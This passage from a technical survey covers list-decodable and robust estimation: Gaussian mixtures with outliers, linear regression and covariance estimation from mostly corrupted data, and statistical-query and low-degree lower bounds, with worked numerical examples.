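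((xᵀAy) A + (Ax)(Ay)ᵀ + (Ay)(Ax)ᵀ)/3.

The first term is a multiple of the unknown matrix A, and each of the other two has rank one. With k components, a suitable combination of several such vector pairs cancels all but one of the matrices A, leaving an error of rank O(k²). The right combination is unknown, so the algorithm tries a fine grid of combinations and lists the results. It uses higher moments to find a small subspace that contains the low-rank errors, and searches this subspace to produce a list of candidate parameters. Some k of these candidates form a mixture close to the true one.

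This list arises because using only a few moments leaves ambiguity, whereas the lists in earlier sections arose because most of the data were false. Here most of the data are genuine, so a tournament on fresh samples can compare the candidate mixtures and return a single answer.

The first version guaranteed an error of order 1/(log(1/η))^C, where C depends on k and goes to 0 as k grows. Even with C = 1, reducing the outliers from 1% to 0.01% would only halve this bound. A revised version improved the error to a fixed power of η for each k. The splitting step produces about 1/α candidate clusters, where α is the smallest weight. One change in the revised version, similar to the merging of nearby means, was to merge candidates with similar estimated covariances, which leaves at most k groups to divide between the two sides of a split.

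In *Settling the Robust Learnability of Mixtures of Gaussians*, Liu and Moitra (2020) achieved an error polynomial in η from the start and recovered each component's parameters as well as the overall distribution. They assumed that the weights are fractions with bounded denominators, that the components differ by at least a constant in total variation distance, and that no covariance is nearly degenerate. Later improvements to the clustering step replaced the condition on denominators with only a lower bound on the weights, and allowed the components to be much closer.

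Liu and Moitra's estimation step does not use list-decoding. They encode the Hermite moments of component i in the function exp(a_i y + b_i y²/2), where a_i and b_i are polynomials whose coefficients come from the component's mean and covariance. The operator ∂/∂y − (a_i + b_i y) maps this function to zero, and applying such operators repeatedly eliminates all components but one. They use this to derive identities showing that two mixtures with different parameters must differ in some moment of bounded degree, by an amount independent of the dimension d. The sum-of-squares method then turns this argument into an algorithm. In the revised version of their paper, Bakshi and colleagues strengthened one of these results to recover parameters.

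### Outliers that outnumber a small group

The algorithm of Bakshi and colleagues accepts components of any weight, but it may miss a component that has fewer points than there are outliers. In *Robust Mixture Learning when Outliers Overwhelm Small Groups* (2024), Dmitriev, Buhai and colleagues studied how to estimate the means of these small components too. Suppose there are seven components, the smallest containing 2% of the data, and another 12% of the data are outliers. The outliers can imitate six more components of the smallest size, so a list of estimates that is sure to cover all the real components needs at least 7 + 6 = 13 entries. In general, the list needs at least k + η/w entries, where k is the number of components, η is the fraction of outliers and w is the smallest component's weight.

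Ordinary list-decoding applies here with α set to w, but the list has on the order of 1/w entries, or 50 in the example. The algorithm treats each group as if it had only 2% of the data and counts all other groups as outliers. For Gaussian groups, the error is therefore of order √log(1/w) for every mean, even that of a group with 30% of the data.

The two-stage algorithm of Dmitriev and colleagues needs to know only a lower bound w on the weights. The first stage divides the data into sets that each contain at most one group, apart from a few stray points:

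1. Run list-decoding with α = w. Around each candidate, draw a small ball and one with three times its radius.
2. Among the candidates whose large ball holds at most twice as many points as the small one, choose the one with the most points in its small ball.
3. Output the points in the large ball as a set, but remove only those in the small ball from the data. Repeat until no candidate qualifies, then output the remaining points as a final set.

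Using two balls prevents the algorithm from cutting a group in half. If the small ball contains a substantial part of a group, the large ball contains nearly all of it. If the small ball contains almost none of the group, removing the ball's points takes little from the group. The limit in step 2 keeps the total size of the sets from growing too large.

The second stage runs list-decoding on each set separately. The group's share of the set is still unknown, so the algorithm tries w, 2w, 3w and so on, adjusted for the size of the set. It labels each candidate with the share that produced it, discards a candidate if too few points lie nearby to justify its label, and keeps only one of several candidates that are close together. The algorithm would thus estimate a large group using roughly its true share instead of the minimum.

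The final list has k + O(η/w) entries, which matches the lower bound up to the constant in the second term. The error for a group of weight w_i is of order √log((w_i + η)/w_i), the same order as if the data contained only that group and the outliers. In the example, ignoring constants, the error falls from 2.0 to 0.6 for a group with 30% of the data and from 2.0 to 1.4 for the smallest group. Dmitriev and colleagues prove that a smaller order of error would require a far longer list. Their guarantee for Gaussians assumes that the means are at least a constant multiple of √log(1/w) apart. The algorithm uses moments of degree log(1/w), so its running time is not polynomial.

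Their experiments used a faster multifilter as the list-decoding step. They generated 10,000 points in 100 dimensions, with the same proportions as the example. Seven groups each held 2% to 30% of the data, and the other 1,200 points were outliers. The groups' means were at least 40 units apart. In one attack, the outliers formed three false clusters near the smallest group, each twice the size of that group. In another, the false clusters lay on a line, 10, 20 and 30 units from that group's mean. In a third, the outliers came from a single broad Gaussian.

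They ran each method 100 times per setting and compared the largest error over the seven means for lists of equal length, usually 7 or 10 entries. The two-stage algorithm had smaller errors than plain list-decoding and two versions of k-means. DBSCAN, a widely used method that looks for dense regions, performed about as well as the two-stage algorithm, although it has no comparable guarantee. The two-stage algorithm needed more tuning: it has seven parameters, and they tested about 250 configurations beforehand.

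A second experiment reduced the lower bound w from 0.2 to 0.02. The data contained two groups with 20% of the points each and one with 4.5%, and more than half of the points were outliers. As w fell, plain list-decoding estimated the mean of a large group less accurately, while the error of the two-stage algorithm stayed roughly constant.

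## Linear regression and covariance from mostly false data, 2019–2026

In linear regression, each example consists of a point x in d dimensions and a number y, called its label. The aim is to find a vector w whose inner product ⟨w, x⟩ with x is close to y. In the list-decodable version, αn of the n examples satisfy y = ⟨w, x⟩ plus noise of standard deviation σ, with x drawn from a distribution such as N(0, I). In the other examples, both x and y are arbitrary. In much of the earlier work on robust regression, the adversary could change only the labels.

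Like mean estimation, list-decodable linear regression covers mixtures, in this case of groups that each follow their own linear function. Two teams independently released the first efficient algorithms in May 2019.

### Why mean estimation does not transfer

When x comes from N(0, I), the vector yx has mean w, so w can be estimated as the mean of the points y_i x_i. But the variance of these points grows with ‖w‖. It is ‖w‖² + σ² in directions perpendicular to w and 2‖w‖² + σ² along w. An error of 1/√α standard deviations is therefore at least ‖w‖/√α, which is more than 3‖w‖ at α = 0.1. Guessing the zero vector, which requires no data, gives an error of only ‖w‖. Methods based on higher moments reduce the factor 1/√α, but it remains larger than 1.

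The general theorem of Charikar and colleagues covers squared loss, but its bound is also uninformative for linear regression. If ‖w‖ = r, the number S that describes the inliers is at least about √2·r, so the bound 18Sr/√α on the excess loss is at least 80r² at α = 0.1, while the zero vector has excess loss of only r²/2. Repeating the algorithm with a smaller radius helped for means because S stayed fixed as r shrank, but in regression S shrinks with r, so no starting radius is large enough for the first step to make progress.

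### Coin flips that fit every coordinate

For some distributions of x, no method can work. Suppose y and the coordinates of x are all independent, and each is 1 or −1 with equal probability. For any coordinate i, half of the examples satisfy y = x_i, and among these x is still uniform on {−1, 1}^d because y is independent of x. At α = 1/2, these examples could therefore be the inliers, with w = e_i, the vector with a 1 in position i and 0 elsewhere.

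The other half satisfy y = −x_i, so −e_i is also possible. These 2d answers are at least √2 apart, so a list with error below 0.7 needs a separate entry for each, or 20,000 entries when d = 10,000. More data would not help, because the labels carry no information about i. The same data are also a clean mixture of two groups, one following e_i and the other −e_i, so a mixture of regressions can be impossible to learn even without false data.

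The lower bound of Karmalkar, Klivans and Kothari (2019), in *List-Decodable Linear Regression*, generalizes this example to α = 1/q for any whole number q ≥ 2. Each coordinate of x is uniform on 0, 1, …, q − 1, and so is y. A fraction 1/q of the examples then satisfies y = x_i, for every i, and the list needs at least d entries. At q = 2, this is the coin-flip example with 0 in place of −1. The bound is d and not 2d because the remaining half satisfies y = 1 − x_i, which is not of the form ⟨w, x⟩. (The paper's separate lemma for q = 2 prints the label as (1 − a)x_i for a coin flip a. That label does depend on i, so the argument needs the general lemma's x_i + a, taken modulo 2.)

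The example works because different vectors give the same label too often. The vectors e_1 and e_2 give the same label whenever x_1 = x_2, which happens for half of all x, so half of the distribution lies on the hyperplane perpendicular to e_1 − e_2. *Anti-concentration* rules this out by requiring that little of the distribution lie near any hyperplane. A standard Gaussian has no mass on any hyperplane, and for a unit vector v, |⟨x, v⟩| is below δ with probability less than 0.8δ.

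### Finding w with unlimited time

Anti-concentration is also sufficient. Karmalkar and colleagues prove that if the inliers are noiseless and every hyperplane through the origin contains less than a fraction α of them, a short list can contain w exactly. In mean estimation, by contrast, a short list always leaves some error.

The obvious method, listing every vector that fits at least αn examples, fails because outliers can make the list exponentially long. For example, each outlier could have x = e_j for some coordinate j, with label 1/√d half the time and −1/√d otherwise. Every vector whose coordinates are all ±1/√d then fits half of the outliers. If α is at most 1/3, half of the outliers make up at least αn examples, so the list has more than 2^d vectors.

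Partitioning the data would avoid this. Suppose the data divide into disjoint sets of at least αn examples, each fitted by its own vector. There are at most 1/α sets, so one of them contains at least a fraction α of the inliers. If that set's vector u differed from w, all these inliers would lie on the hyperplane ⟨x, u − w⟩ = 0, which would contradict anti-concentration, so u = w.

Such a partition may not exist, but a random set can take its place. Each possible set consists of αn examples that some vector fits exactly. The random set is drawn from the probability distribution over these sets that minimizes Σ p_i², where p_i is the probability that the set contains example i. As in the sum-of-squares method for means, this choice ensures that the random set contains, on average, at least a fraction α of the inliers. With Gaussian inliers, 20/α independent draws are enough to find a set with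 many inliers, and the vector that fits that set is w. For α = 0.1, the list contains 200 vectors.

### The two algorithms of 2019

Searching over distributions of subsets is NP-hard, so both teams replaced the distribution with a pseudo-expectation Ẽ from the sum-of-squares method. The program of Karmalkar and colleagues again has 0–1 variables, here s_i, that select a subset of αn examples. In place of a moment bound, it requires that a vector u of length at most 1 fit the subset exactly:

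s_i(y_i − ⟨u, x_i⟩) = 0 for every i.

The algorithm minimizes Σ Ẽ[s_i]² and then rounds as in the degree-two case for means, building on a method by Kothari and Steurer. It picks about 1/α examples at random and, for each, lists the vector Ẽ[s_i u]/Ẽ[s_i], which Karmalkar and colleagues call the example's vote.

The proof needs anti-concentration in the form of a polynomial inequality. Karmalkar and colleagues use a polynomial p with p(0) = 1 whose square is small on average over the inliers. If an inlier x_i is in the subset, both u and w fit it, so ⟨x_i, u − w⟩ = 0 and p(⟨x_i, u − w⟩) = 1. Therefore

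Σ s_i‖u − w‖² ≤ Σ ‖u − w‖² p(⟨x_i, u − w⟩)²,

where both sums run over the inliers. If the right-hand side is at most α²ε²/4 per inlier, the votes of the inliers are within ε of w on average.

The polynomial p must have a very high degree for p² to be small on average. The best polynomial of degree two is 1 − z²/3, whose square averages 2/3 over a standard Gaussian. At degree 100 the smallest possible average is 0.12, and at degree t it falls only like 1/√t. For α = 0.1 and ε = 0.5, the proof needs a polynomial of degree about four million.

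The running time is (d/(αε))^O(1/(α⁸ε⁸)) for Gaussian x. The abstract treats ε as a constant and gives (d/α)^O(1/α⁸). The list has O(1/α) entries. With noise, the error is of order σ/α + ε, so when ‖w‖ = 1 the result is useful only if σ is well below α.

The inliers must also have a sum-of-squares proof of anti-concentration. Karmalkar and colleagues found one for Gaussians and for other spherically symmetric distributions with light enough tails. They could also handle x whose coordinates are independent random signs, if all coordinates of w have the same magnitude. Two such vectors w are close if they differ in few coordinates. If they differ in 100, they have the same inner product with x for only 8% of all x.

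Raghavendra and Yau (2019), in *List Decodable Learning via Sum of Squares*, minimize the same sum but add constraints. The selected points must have nearly Gaussian moments, their residuals y_i − ⟨u, x_i⟩ must be small on average, and u must be the least-squares fit to them. The rounding differs more. A vote in the other algorithm is the value of u after *conditioning* once, that is, after assuming that one particular example is in the subset. Raghavendra and Yau condition many times:

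1. Find the direction in which u varies most under Ẽ.
2. Pick an example at random, favoring those that contribute most to this variation.
3. Condition on the example being in the subset with probability Ẽ[s_i], and otherwise on its being outside.
4. Repeat until u varies little in every direction, then return Ẽ[u].

This takes on the order of 1/α⁴ rounds. If w is within distance ρ of the origin when the search begins, the result is within ρ/2 of w with probability of order α, so about 1/α runs produce a list with one such vector. For each u on the list, the algorithm then subtracts ⟨u, x_i⟩ from every label and starts again with half the radius. It stops when the error is of order σ/α^1.5.

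The required accuracy no longer affects the degree of the program, but each halving of the error multiplies the length of the list by about 1/α. In an example from the paper, with α = 1/4, ‖w‖ = 1 and σ = 10⁻⁷, reaching the final error takes about 20 halvings. Even if each multiplies the length by only 4, the final list has about 10¹² entries. The list is therefore very long, even though its length does not depend on d.

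### Subspaces, and a cheaper way to reduce the error

A noiseless regression example (x, y) lies on the hyperplane perpendicular to (w, −1) in d + 1 dimensions. Regression is therefore a special case of *subspace recovery*, in which the inliers lie in an unknown subspace of dimension r. *List Decodable Subspace Recovery* (Raghavendra and Yau, 2020) and *List-Decodable Subspace Recovery* (Bakshi and Kothari, 2020) gave the first efficient list-decoding algorithms for this problem in February 2020. The error of both algorithms grew with r.

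The usual measure of error is the Frobenius distance D between the projection matrices of the two subspaces. In a revised version, Bakshi and Kothari reduced D to O(1/α) in any dimension, with O(1/α) list entries and a running time whose exponent does not depend on α. Their result does not require anti-concentration and holds even when the coordinates of x are random signs, the case in which regression is impossible.

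Suppose a wrong subspace of the same dimension, at distance D from the true one, contains a fraction α of the inliers. If the inliers are Gaussian, their squared distance from the wrong subspace has average D²/2 and variance at most D². This squared distance is zero for a fraction α of the inliers, and by Chebyshev's inequality that fraction is at most D²/(D²/2)² = 4/D². So D is at most 2/√α, or 6.3 at α = 0.1. The argument requires only a bound on the variance of quadratic polynomials, which also holds for random signs. The efficient algorithm requires a sum-of-squares version of such bounds, and it guarantees a distance of O(1/α).

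Two random 5,000-dimensional subspaces of a 10,000-dimensional space are about 71 apart, but two hyperplanes are never more than √2 apart. An error bound of 1/α is therefore trivially true for regression and does not contradict the lower bound.

To reach a small error ε, Bakshi and Kothari add anti-concentration back in. Let a be the fraction of the inliers that the chosen subset contains. The certificate proves an inequality of the form (a − b)D ≤ 0, where b is the error from replacing an indicator function with a polynomial. For an actual subset with a > b, this means D = 0. A pseudo-expectation gives only the averaged statement Ẽ[aD] ≤ b·Ẽ[D]. If D is at most 10, for example, making b smaller reduces the right-hand side, but this requires a polynomial of degree about 1/b².

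Their *powering trick* instead gives (a^t − b^t)D ≤ 0, and so Ẽ[a^t D] ≤ b^t·Ẽ[D]. Since a is at least α on average, Ẽ[a^t] is at least α^t. With b = α/2, the average of D, weighted by a^t, is then at most 10/2^t. Increasing t by 1 halves this bound, and t = 14 brings the error below 0.001. Applied to regression with Gaussian x, the trick reduces the exponent of n from order 1/(αε)⁴ to order 1/α⁴ + log(1/ε), but makes the list longer.

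### Covariances with very different scales

Linear regression and subspace recovery are both special cases of estimating an unknown covariance matrix Σ. In regression, the covariance of the pairs (x, y) has one direction with variance zero, and in subspace recovery the covariance may have many such directions. Ivkov and Kothari (2022) gave the first efficient algorithm for arbitrary Gaussian inliers in *List-decodable Covariance Estimation*.

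Previous methods could not handle variances of very different sizes, because the error term in the anti-concentration certificate scales with the largest variance. If one direction has variance 1 and another has variance K, a useful certificate needs degree at least of order K, and the degree appears in the exponent of the running time. According to Ivkov and Kothari, the earlier approach appears to fail even when Σ has variances 0, 1 and 1 + log d.

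Their algorithm first subtracts random pairs of points, which makes the mean zero and leaves a fraction α² of inliers. It then alternates between three steps:

1. *Restriction.* Rescale the data to have variance 1 in every direction, and remove outliers that give some direction heavy tails.
2. *Coarse recovery.* Use a sum-of-squares program to list candidates for Σ. One of them is accurate up to a constant factor in directions where the inliers have a substantial share of the variance. In the other directions, it shows only that their variance is small.
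3. *Splitting.* If a candidate has very small variance in some direction v, remove all points far from zero along v. Do this separately for each candidate, then return to step 1 with the remaining points.

If the candidate in step 3 is good, few inliers are far from zero along v. Many other points must then be far from zero, because the whole dataset has variance 1 along v and no heavy tails. By the Paley–Zygmund inequality, if the fourth moment along v is at most 3, at least 18.75% of the points are more than 1/2 from zero. This weak form of anti-concentration follows from moment bounds alone, so it needs no high-degree certificate.

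As in a multifilter, the algorithm drops a branch when too few points remain to include most of the inliers. Every split removes at least an α^O(1) fraction of the points, so the number of rounds depends only on α. The final list has 2^poly(1/α) entries, where poly(1/α) is a polynomial in 1/α. For fixed α, the sample size and running time are polynomial in d, even under strong contamination.

One candidate Σ̂ on the list is accurate in every direction up to a factor Δ that is polynomial in 1/α. Some such factor is unavoidable because a clean sample from N(0, 1) contains a fraction α of points that look exactly like a sample from N(0, α²). At α = 0.1, for example, no method can determine whether the inliers' variance is 1 or 0.01.

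A constant factor sounds too crude for regression, but a constant multiple of zero is still zero. Let x come from N(0, I), with Gaussian noise, and choose û so that the vector (û, −1) has the smallest possible variance under Σ̂. The true variance along (w, −1) is σ², so the smallest variance under Σ̂ is at most Δσ². The true variance along (û, −1) is then at most Δ²σ². But it is also equal to ‖û − w‖² + σ², and therefore

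‖û − w‖ ≤ Δσ.

Without noise, û equals w up to rounding error. The algorithm does not require the covariance of x or the length of w as input.

The table compares the four algorithms for Gaussian x, leaving out constants in the exponents. ε is the target error when there is no noise.

| Algorithm | Running time | Error | List length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karmalkar and colleagues, 2019 | n^(1/(αε)⁴) | ε + σ/α | 1/α |
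| Raghavendra and Yau, 2019 | n^(1/α⁴) per list entry | σ/α^1.5 | (‖w‖/σ)^log(1/α) |
| Bakshi and Kothari, revised version | n^(1/α⁴ + log(1/ε)) | ε | (1/α)^(log(1/α) + log(1/ε)) |
| Ivkov and Kothari, 2022 | n^poly(1/α) | exact without noise | 2^poly(1/α) |

Here n is at least d raised to a power of 1/α, and *Statistical Query Lower Bounds for List-Decodable Linear Regression* (2021) gives evidence that efficient algorithms cannot avoid a requirement of this kind. The limit seems to be computational, since *A Spectral Algorithm for List-Decodable Covariance Estimation in Relative Frobenius Norm* (2023) notes that a number of samples polynomial in d/α is enough if running time is unlimited. Ivkov and Kothari expect that the list could also shrink to the optimal O(1/α).

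Their algorithm also improves the clustering of Gaussian mixtures with arbitrary covariances. For k equally weighted components that barely overlap, it needs d^poly(k) samples and tolerates a fraction of outliers of order 1/k². The best earlier method needed d^(k^O(k)) samples and tolerated a fraction far below k^(−O(k)).

### Gaussian states of light

In October 2026, Arulandu, Chen and colleagues applied the covariance algorithm to quantum physics in *Finding Gaussian Structure in Bosonic States*. A *Gaussian state* is a type of quantum state of light that standard optical equipment can produce. Real devices often prepare states that are only partly Gaussian. Given many copies of an unknown state, the task is to find the pure Gaussian state with the highest *fidelity* to it. Fidelity measures the overlap between two states on a scale from 0 to 1.

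Heterodyne measurement turns each copy of the state into a point. For a Gaussian state, these points are samples from an ordinary Gaussian distribution whose mean and covariance identify the state. If the best fidelity is only α, the distribution of the points shares at least α/2 of its mass with the right Gaussian. The shared part may be a biased selection from that Gaussian, as under strong contamination, but the algorithm of Ivkov and Kothari can handle this. Covariances matter because *squeezing*, a common operation in optics, makes the variance very small in one direction and very large in another.

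The candidates are too inaccurate to be the final answer, so Arulandu and colleagues use each one to undo most of the squeezing and then measure again in the new coordinates. They prune the results to O(1/α) choices of coordinates per round. The number of rounds grows only as log log E, where E is the energy of the best Gaussian state. After the last round, that state contains few photons on average in at least one choice of coordinates, so the algorithm can search a much smaller space of states.

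The algorithm outputs a single state whose fidelity is within ε of the best possible. For fixed ε, its running time is polynomial in the number of modes (the independent components of the light). Arulandu and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can run in time polynomial in both the number of modes and 1/ε unless quantum computers can efficiently solve all problems in NP.

### Several examples from each source

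Regression becomes much easier if the examples arrive in batches and each genuine batch contains b independent inliers. A batch might hold all the ratings by one user. A fraction α of the batches is genuine, and the others are arbitrary.

Batches remove the ambiguity in the coin-flip example. If labels are random, every label in a batch of size b satisfies y = x_i with probability 2^(−b). Once b exceeds log₂(1/α), this probability is below α, so too few batches fit e_i for it to be a possible answer.

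Batches also make mean estimation useful. The average of yx over a genuine batch of b samples has mean w, and its variance is b times smaller than that of a single sample. Mean estimation on the batch averages gives an error of order (‖w‖ + σ)/√(αb). When b is well above 1/α and the noise is small, this error is less than ‖w‖/2, so one can subtract the estimate's predictions from the labels and estimate again. Repeating this reduces the error to order σ/√(αb).

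*Efficient List-Decodable Regression using Batches* (Das, Jain and colleagues, 2022) gives an algorithm that achieves this error up to logarithmic factors, using batches of about 1/α examples and returning a list of O(1/α²) vectors. It runs in time polynomial in both d and 1/α, which no algorithm in the table does.

*Batch List-Decodable Linear Regression via Higher Moments* (2025), by Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, reduced the required batch size to order α^(−c) for any fixed c > 0, if the moments of x up to a degree of order 1/c have sum-of-squares certificates. The error is of order σα^(−c/2)/√b, and the list has the optimal length O(1/α). For α = 0.0001 and c = 1/4, ignoring constants, a batch needs 10 examples instead of 10,000. A smaller c requires higher-degree moments and more batches, with the number of batches growing like d^O(1/c).

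## Evidence that faster algorithms do not exist, 2017–2026

The best algorithms for Gaussian means take time d^O(log(1/α)) to reach the optimal error, and those for regression take d^poly(1/α). Yet polynomially many examples in d and 1/α contain enough information to solve both problems. The usual tools of complexity theory, such as NP-hardness, concern worst-case inputs, but the inliers here are random samples, so these tools seem unable to explain the gap. Researchers have instead proved that broad classes of algorithms fail.

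### Algorithms that see only averages

A statistical query algorithm has access only to approximate averages over the data distribution, not to individual examples. It chooses a function q of one example, with values between −1 and 1, and receives the average of q with an error of at most τ, the query's *tolerance*. Estimating an average this accurately from data takes about 1/τ² samples, so a tolerance of 0.001 corresponds to about a million samples.

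Michael Kearns introduced the statistical query model in 1993. In *Statistical Query Lower Bounds for Robust Estimation of High-Dimensional Gaussians*, Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart (2017) explain that it covers spectral methods, moment methods and many kinds of local search. It also covers the filter for a minority of outliers, because that filter needs only averages, eigenvectors and thresholds. It does not cover methods that look for exact relations among a few particular examples.

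### Hiding the inliers in one direction

The same paper introduced the construction behind nearly all the lower bounds. Given a distribution A on the real line and a random direction v in d dimensions, the construction defines a distribution P_v that follows A along v and a standard Gaussian in all perpendicular directions.

For mean estimation, A must contain α · N(δ, 1). P_v then contains α · N(δv, I), so the inliers' mean is δv, and an accurate estimate of it reveals v. If the first t moments of A equal those of N(0, 1), every polynomial of degree at most t has the same average over P_v as over N(0, I), whatever v is.

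Suppose α = 0.01 and δ = 5. Let A consist of 1% N(5, 1), 1% N(−5, 1) and 98% N(0, 0.49). The two small groups contribute 0.02 × (25 + 1) = 0.52 to the variance and the large one contributes 0.48, for a total of 1 up to rounding. The odd moments are zero by symmetry, so the first three moments match those of N(0, 1).

Matching five moments requires moving the inliers closer to the center. With δ = 2.5, A can consist of 1% N(2.5, 1), 1% N(−2.5, 1), and 49% each of N(0.806, 0.222) and N(−0.806, 0.222).

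| Moment | N(0, 1) | A with δ = 5 | A with δ = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 16.3 | 3 |
| 6 | 15 | 525 | 25.7 |

In the second case, an algorithm that uses moments to find v needs at least the sixth moments, and in 10,000 dimensions there are about 10²¹ different sixth moments. For general t, the distribution that Diakonikolas and colleagues used to prove limits on short lists matches t moments with δ of order α^(-1/t).

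### Why each query reveals so little

A query provides information about v only if its average over P_v differs from its average over N(0, I) by more than τ. Otherwise, the oracle may return the average over N(0, I). Testing a random direction u does not help, because the projection of P_v onto u is almost exactly Gaussian unless u is close to v.

More general queries do little better, because the distributions P_v for different directions are nearly uncorrelated. Measured relative to N(0, I), the correlation between P_v and P_v′ is

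Σ c_k² (v·v′)^k,

where the sum runs over k > t and c_k is the average over A of the k-th Hermite polynomial, scaled to variance 1 under N(0, 1). In the example with δ = 2.5, the first term is 0.16 × (v·v′)⁶. Two random directions in 10,000 dimensions have an inner product of about 0.01, which makes this term about 10⁻¹³.

A vector of length 1 can have at most 1/τ² coordinates larger than τ. For the same reason, a query can detect only on the order of 1/τ² of these nearly uncorrelated distributions, as long as τ² is well above their correlation. There are exponentially many nearly perpendicular directions, so an algorithm must either make exponentially many queries or reduce τ to about the square root of the correlation. That square root is of order d^(-(t+1)/4). For t = 5 and d = 10,000, τ would be about 10⁻⁶, which corresponds to about 10¹² samples.

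### The theorem for means

In 2017, Diakonikolas and colleagues applied this argument to list-decodable means. Suppose a statistical query algorithm returns a list with an entry within c_t · α^(-1/t) of the inliers' mean, where c_t depends only on t. Then it must do at least one of the following:

- use a query with tolerance d^(-Ω(t)), multiplied by a factor exp(O(α^(-2/t))) that does not depend on d
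- make exponentially many queries, meaning exp(d^c) for some constant c > 0
- return an exponentially long list

(The formal version of the theorem omits the minus sign in the exponent of d, but the version in the introduction includes it.)

The optimal error √log(1/α) equals α^(-1/t) when t is 2 log(1/α)/log log(1/α). Because t grows without limit as α shrinks, no statistical query algorithm can reach the optimal error with complexity polynomial in both d and 1/α. The known algorithms, with exponents of order log(1/α), come close to this bound.

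The theorem is compatible with an algorithm that uses few samples but exponentially many queries. Such an algorithm can test every direction in a fine net over the sphere. No query needs high accuracy, so for fixed α, about d samples are enough to answer them all.

### The theorem for regression

In regression, the outliers must mask w at every value of the label y. Suppose ‖w‖ = 1 and the inliers have no noise. Every inlier with label 0 then satisfies ⟨w, x⟩ = 0, so these inliers form a spike at 0 along w, which the outliers must mask.

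For example, a distribution with two thirds of its mass at 0 and one sixth each at √3 and −√3 has variance 1 and fourth moment 3, and it matches the first five moments of N(0, 1). A distribution with less mass at 0 can match more moments. Gauss–Hermite quadrature, a classical method of numerical integration, gives one with 12% of its mass at 0 that matches 201 moments. Certificates of anti-concentration also need polynomials of such high degree because a distribution with a point mass can match so many Gaussian moments.

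For labels far from 0, the spike lies farther out, and hiding it takes a larger share of outliers. The adversary can do this because few inliers have such labels. *Statistical Query Lower Bounds for List-Decodable Linear Regression* uses linear programming duality to prove that suitable outliers exist for every label, without constructing them.

The resulting theorem assumes ‖w‖ ≤ 1 and noise σ ≤ α. To produce a list containing a vector within 1/4 of w, a statistical query algorithm must use a query with tolerance at most d^(-Ω(1/√α))/σ, make exponentially many queries, or return an exponentially long list. An algorithm with unlimited time can use on the order of d/α³ samples to return a list of O(1/α) vectors, at least one of which has error of order (σ/α)√log(1/α).

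The algorithms of 2019 use d^O(1/α⁴) samples and d^O(1/α⁸) time. At α = 0.01, ignoring constants, the exponent in the lower bound is 10, while the algorithms' exponents are 10⁸ for samples and 10¹⁶ for time. The theorem explains why the exponent grows with 1/α, but it does not rule out algorithms with far smaller exponents.

It also shows that, within the model, regression with arbitrary outliers is harder than regression on clean mixtures. For mixtures of k equally common, well-separated linear functions, a 2020 algorithm that fits the model has complexity that grows with k only as k^polylog(k). No algorithm in the model can match this for list-decoding with α = 1/k.

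### The lattice exception

These theorems hold unconditionally for statistical query algorithms, but they do not apply to other algorithms. A standard example of this limitation is learning a parity function, which outputs whether the sum of a hidden subset of the input bits is odd. Statistical query algorithms need exponential resources to learn it, but Gaussian elimination learns it easily from noiseless data.

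Zadik, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Lattice-Based Methods Surpass Sum-of-Squares in Clustering*, found a similar exception among hidden-direction problems. Suppose A takes only the values 0, √3 and −√3, as in the example above. Every sample z_i then satisfies ⟨z_i, v⟩ = √3 · x_i for an unknown integer x_i. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. Take d + 1 samples. In d dimensions they must be linearly dependent, so compute numbers λ_i, not all zero, with Σ λ_i z_i = 0.
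2. Taking the inner product with v gives Σ λ_i x_i = 0. This equation no longer contains v, only known coefficients and unknown integers.
3. Find the integers with the Lenstra–Lenstra–Lovász (LLL) algorithm, which looks for short vectors in a lattice.
4. Solve the linear equations ⟨z_i, v⟩ = √3 · x_i for v, up to its sign.

If A takes the values 1 and −1, the algorithm again needs only d + 1 samples. The best previous efficient method needed about d² samples, and lower bounds for other classes of algorithms had suggested that efficient algorithms could not use fewer. In 10,000 dimensions, the algorithm needs 10,001 samples instead of about 100 million.

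LLL may find a vector 2^(d/2) times longer than the shortest one, so the method needs coefficients precise enough to rule out accidental solutions of that size. The algorithm keeps about d⁴ log² d bits of each coefficient, which is more than two billion for d = 100.

The algorithm therefore fails with even slight noise. When the values along v are noisy, the correct integers make the sum in step 2 small but not zero. In 100 dimensions, there are about 10⁴⁸ ways to assign −1, 0 or 1 to 101 samples. If the noise is of order 10⁻⁶, more than 10⁴⁰ of them give a sum about as small as the correct one. Diakonikolas and Kane independently developed a similar algorithm that tolerates noise, but only if the noise is exponentially small in d.

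The exception does not affect the theorem for means, because inliers from N(μ, I) have variance 1 along v. In regression, the noise could be tiny, but the theorem's tolerance bound is divided by σ, so it imposes no restriction when σ is extremely small.

### Low-degree tests

A low-degree test computes a polynomial of limited degree from the whole sample. Unlike a statistical query, the polynomial can combine several examples. The two hypotheses here are N(0, I) and P_v for a random v. The test succeeds if the polynomial's averages under them differ by much more than its standard deviation.

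Brennan and colleagues proved in 2021 that statistical query algorithms and low-degree polynomial tests are essentially equivalent in power under conditions that hidden-direction problems satisfy. The statistical query lower bounds for means and regression therefore also apply to low-degree tests, but the resulting low-degree bounds are not independent evidence of hardness.

In 2018, Samuel Hopkins conjectured that low-degree tests are as powerful as any efficient algorithm for a class of symmetric, noise-tolerant problems. The noise condition excludes parity and the lattice example. Wein (2025), in *Computational Complexity of Statistics*, argues that low-degree polynomials capture the best known methods for many such problems, but warns against overconfidence in the resulting conjectures.

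Three recent results support his caution. In 2025, Buhai, Hsieh, Jain and Kothari refuted a concrete version of the conjecture with a problem based on list decoding of error-correcting codes. The problem has a quasi-polynomial-time algorithm that the low-degree bounds fail to predict.

*PTF Testing Lower Bounds for Non-Gaussian Component Analysis*, also published in 2025, by Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, studies tests that compare a polynomial with any threshold, whatever the polynomial's standard deviation. For some distributions A, such a test needs only about d^(t/4) samples, rather than the d^(t/2) that earlier bounds predict. For t = 8 and d = 10,000, that is 10⁸ instead of 10¹⁶. But the paper also proves that efficient tests of this kind need at least about d^(t/4) samples, including for list-decodable means, so the exponent still grows with t, at half the rate in the earlier bounds.

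The third result concerns anti-concentration, which the regression algorithms rely on. *Low-Degree Method Fails to Predict Robust Subspace Recovery* (Jia and Vijayaraghavan, 2026) constructs data in which a small fraction α of the points lie exactly at 0. With d = 10,000 and α = 0.01, about 900 samples contain roughly nine such points. An algorithm can look for these points, even if noise moves them slightly, but low-degree tests fail.

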